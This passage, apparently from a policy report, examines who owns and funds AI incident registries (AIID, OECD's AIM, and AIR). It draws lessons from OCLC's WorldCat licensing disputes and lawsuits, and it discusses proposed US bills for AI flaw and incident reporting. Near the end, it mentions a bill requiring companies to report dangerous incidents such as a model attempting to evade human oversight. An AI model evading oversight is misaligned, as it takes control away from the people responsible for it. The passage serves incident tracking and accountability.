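WorldCat has had secure funding, because libraries pay to use it, but its members have fought over ownership. In November 2008 OCLC announced a new policy on the use and transfer of WorldCat records to replace its 1987 guidelines. The first version would have required libraries to add a notice of the policy to records they took from WorldCat. It also barred uses that substantially reproduced the catalogue's function, purpose or size.

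OCLC argued that a rival could otherwise copy the catalogue without sharing its costs. Many librarians replied that they had written the records and that OCLC was claiming control over their work without consulting them. The activist Aaron Swartz, who had worked on the free catalogue Open Library, organised a petition against the policy. OCLC handed the question to a review board and withdrew the policy in 2009. In 2010 it replaced the policy with a statement of members' rights and responsibilities, written after consultation. In 2012 it recommended an open licence for libraries that wanted to publish their catalogue data.

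The dispute damaged trust in OCLC's management more than it damaged the catalogue. Members protested but kept cataloguing, and many libraries joined the trial that opened master records to more editors, even though it began at the height of the argument. Loyalty may partly explain this, but leaving would also have been expensive because no other catalogue of that size existed.

Later lawsuits tested how far OCLC would go to protect the data:

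- In 2010 SkyRiver, a small competitor, sued OCLC under antitrust law. It alleged that OCLC charged libraries much more to list their holdings if they had moved their cataloguing to SkyRiver. The plaintiffs dropped the case in 2013.
- In 2022 OCLC sued the information company Clarivate over MetaDoor, a planned free service through which libraries would share records. OCLC alleged that Clarivate was encouraging its members to break their contracts. The companies settled within months, and Clarivate stopped developing the service.
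- In 2024 OCLC sued Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books, for copying WorldCat's data on a huge scale.

Members have reason to view these cases differently. Action against mass copying protects something they pay for. The MetaDoor case was more awkward for them, because the alleged breach of contract would have been their own sharing of catalogue records with other libraries. It is hard to tell how much trust OCLC lost over it, because libraries that disapprove still need WorldCat every day.

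The comparison only partly holds for AI incident registries, because none has paying members who could revolt or a catalogue valuable enough to sue over. But their contributors are in a similar position. A university that enters a large collection in AIID should know beforehand whether it may publish the same records elsewhere, and whether a later owner could change those terms.

### Who stands behind the AI registries

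Three AI registries have very different owners:

| | AIID | AIM | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | OECD, an organisation of governments | Compiled by staff at Anaconda; Enkrypt AI hosts the website |
| Funding | A small budget, partly from donations | Mainly member governments, through the OECD | Apparently the companies |
| Copies | Complete database | 100 results at a time | Complete data, including merge decisions |
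| Limits on reuse | Publishers own the stored articles | Few for the summaries, perhaps, since software wrote them | Few, since it holds short quotations and links |
| Possible conflict | Its director also advises companies | Governments and OpenAI appear in entries | Its host sells AI security |

McGregor began AIID with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, and later moved it to an organisation set up to run it. Anyone can download the complete database, so the records would probably survive if that organisation closed, but the editors' judgement would be lost. If two groups each continued from a copy, they might give the same incident number to different events. Publishing a plan that names a successor would prevent this and cost almost nothing.

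A licence covers only what the licensor owns. AIID can let people reuse its editors' descriptions, but it also stores the full text of news articles that belong to their publishers. A successor in another country might have to remove those articles and lose much of the evidence. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) avoids most of this problem by keeping only a quotation and a link, though it loses the rest of the source if the page disappears. People in the US may be able to copy AIM's summaries whatever the OECD's terms are, because US law gives no copyright to text without a human author.

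McGregor has another possible conflict. He edits AIID, which describes companies' incidents, and he is working with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, on how such companies can learn from incidents without adding to their legal liability. Both jobs call for the same expertise, and one need not affect the other. But AIID has only two editors, so it can't easily give an entry to someone with no connection to the company.

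The OECD has the most stable income of the three, and no single company could close AIM by withdrawing. AIM's entries sometimes concern governments, however. It has listed allegations that officials of the United States, an OECD member, obstructed inquiries into chip smuggling, so membership has not kept such stories out. AIM also has a less obvious dependence on OpenAI, because it uses the company's models to classify which events are incidents, including events involving OpenAI. The OECD could test for bias by having another developer's model classify the same articles and comparing how often each model labels stories about OpenAI as incidents.

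AIR has the clearest commercial conflict of interest, because a company that sells protection for AI agents benefits if agents look dangerous. Its published figures show no obvious bias that way. Kumar and colleagues left driverless vehicles and other physical machines out of their main group, although including them would have made agents look more dangerous. Continuity is a harder problem, since a company can drop a project that no longer helps its business. Open data would let others keep the existing records, but it wouldn't keep the website running or the curators adding new ones.

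### A proposed federal database

Governments could pay for an AI registry directly, as the US does for CVE. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) would move the US in that direction. Deborah Ross introduced it in the House on 18 June 2026 with Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer, and it went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

*H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would direct the standards agency NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary program to report and track AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee. The bill supports common definitions, technical standards and a national database. McGregor, who advises governments to begin with security incidents, welcomes the voluntary start and the attention to definitions, because these could later extend to other kinds of harm. He expects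 a difficult political argument over terms and thresholds.

Another bill would compel companies to report incidents, including companies that would never do so voluntarily. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

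H.R. 9333 would have NIST, which can no longer enrich every CVE record, run the national database. NIST has the technical experience, but a database of AI flaws would need its own staff and a multi-year budget, or it would have to share staff with the vulnerability database. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
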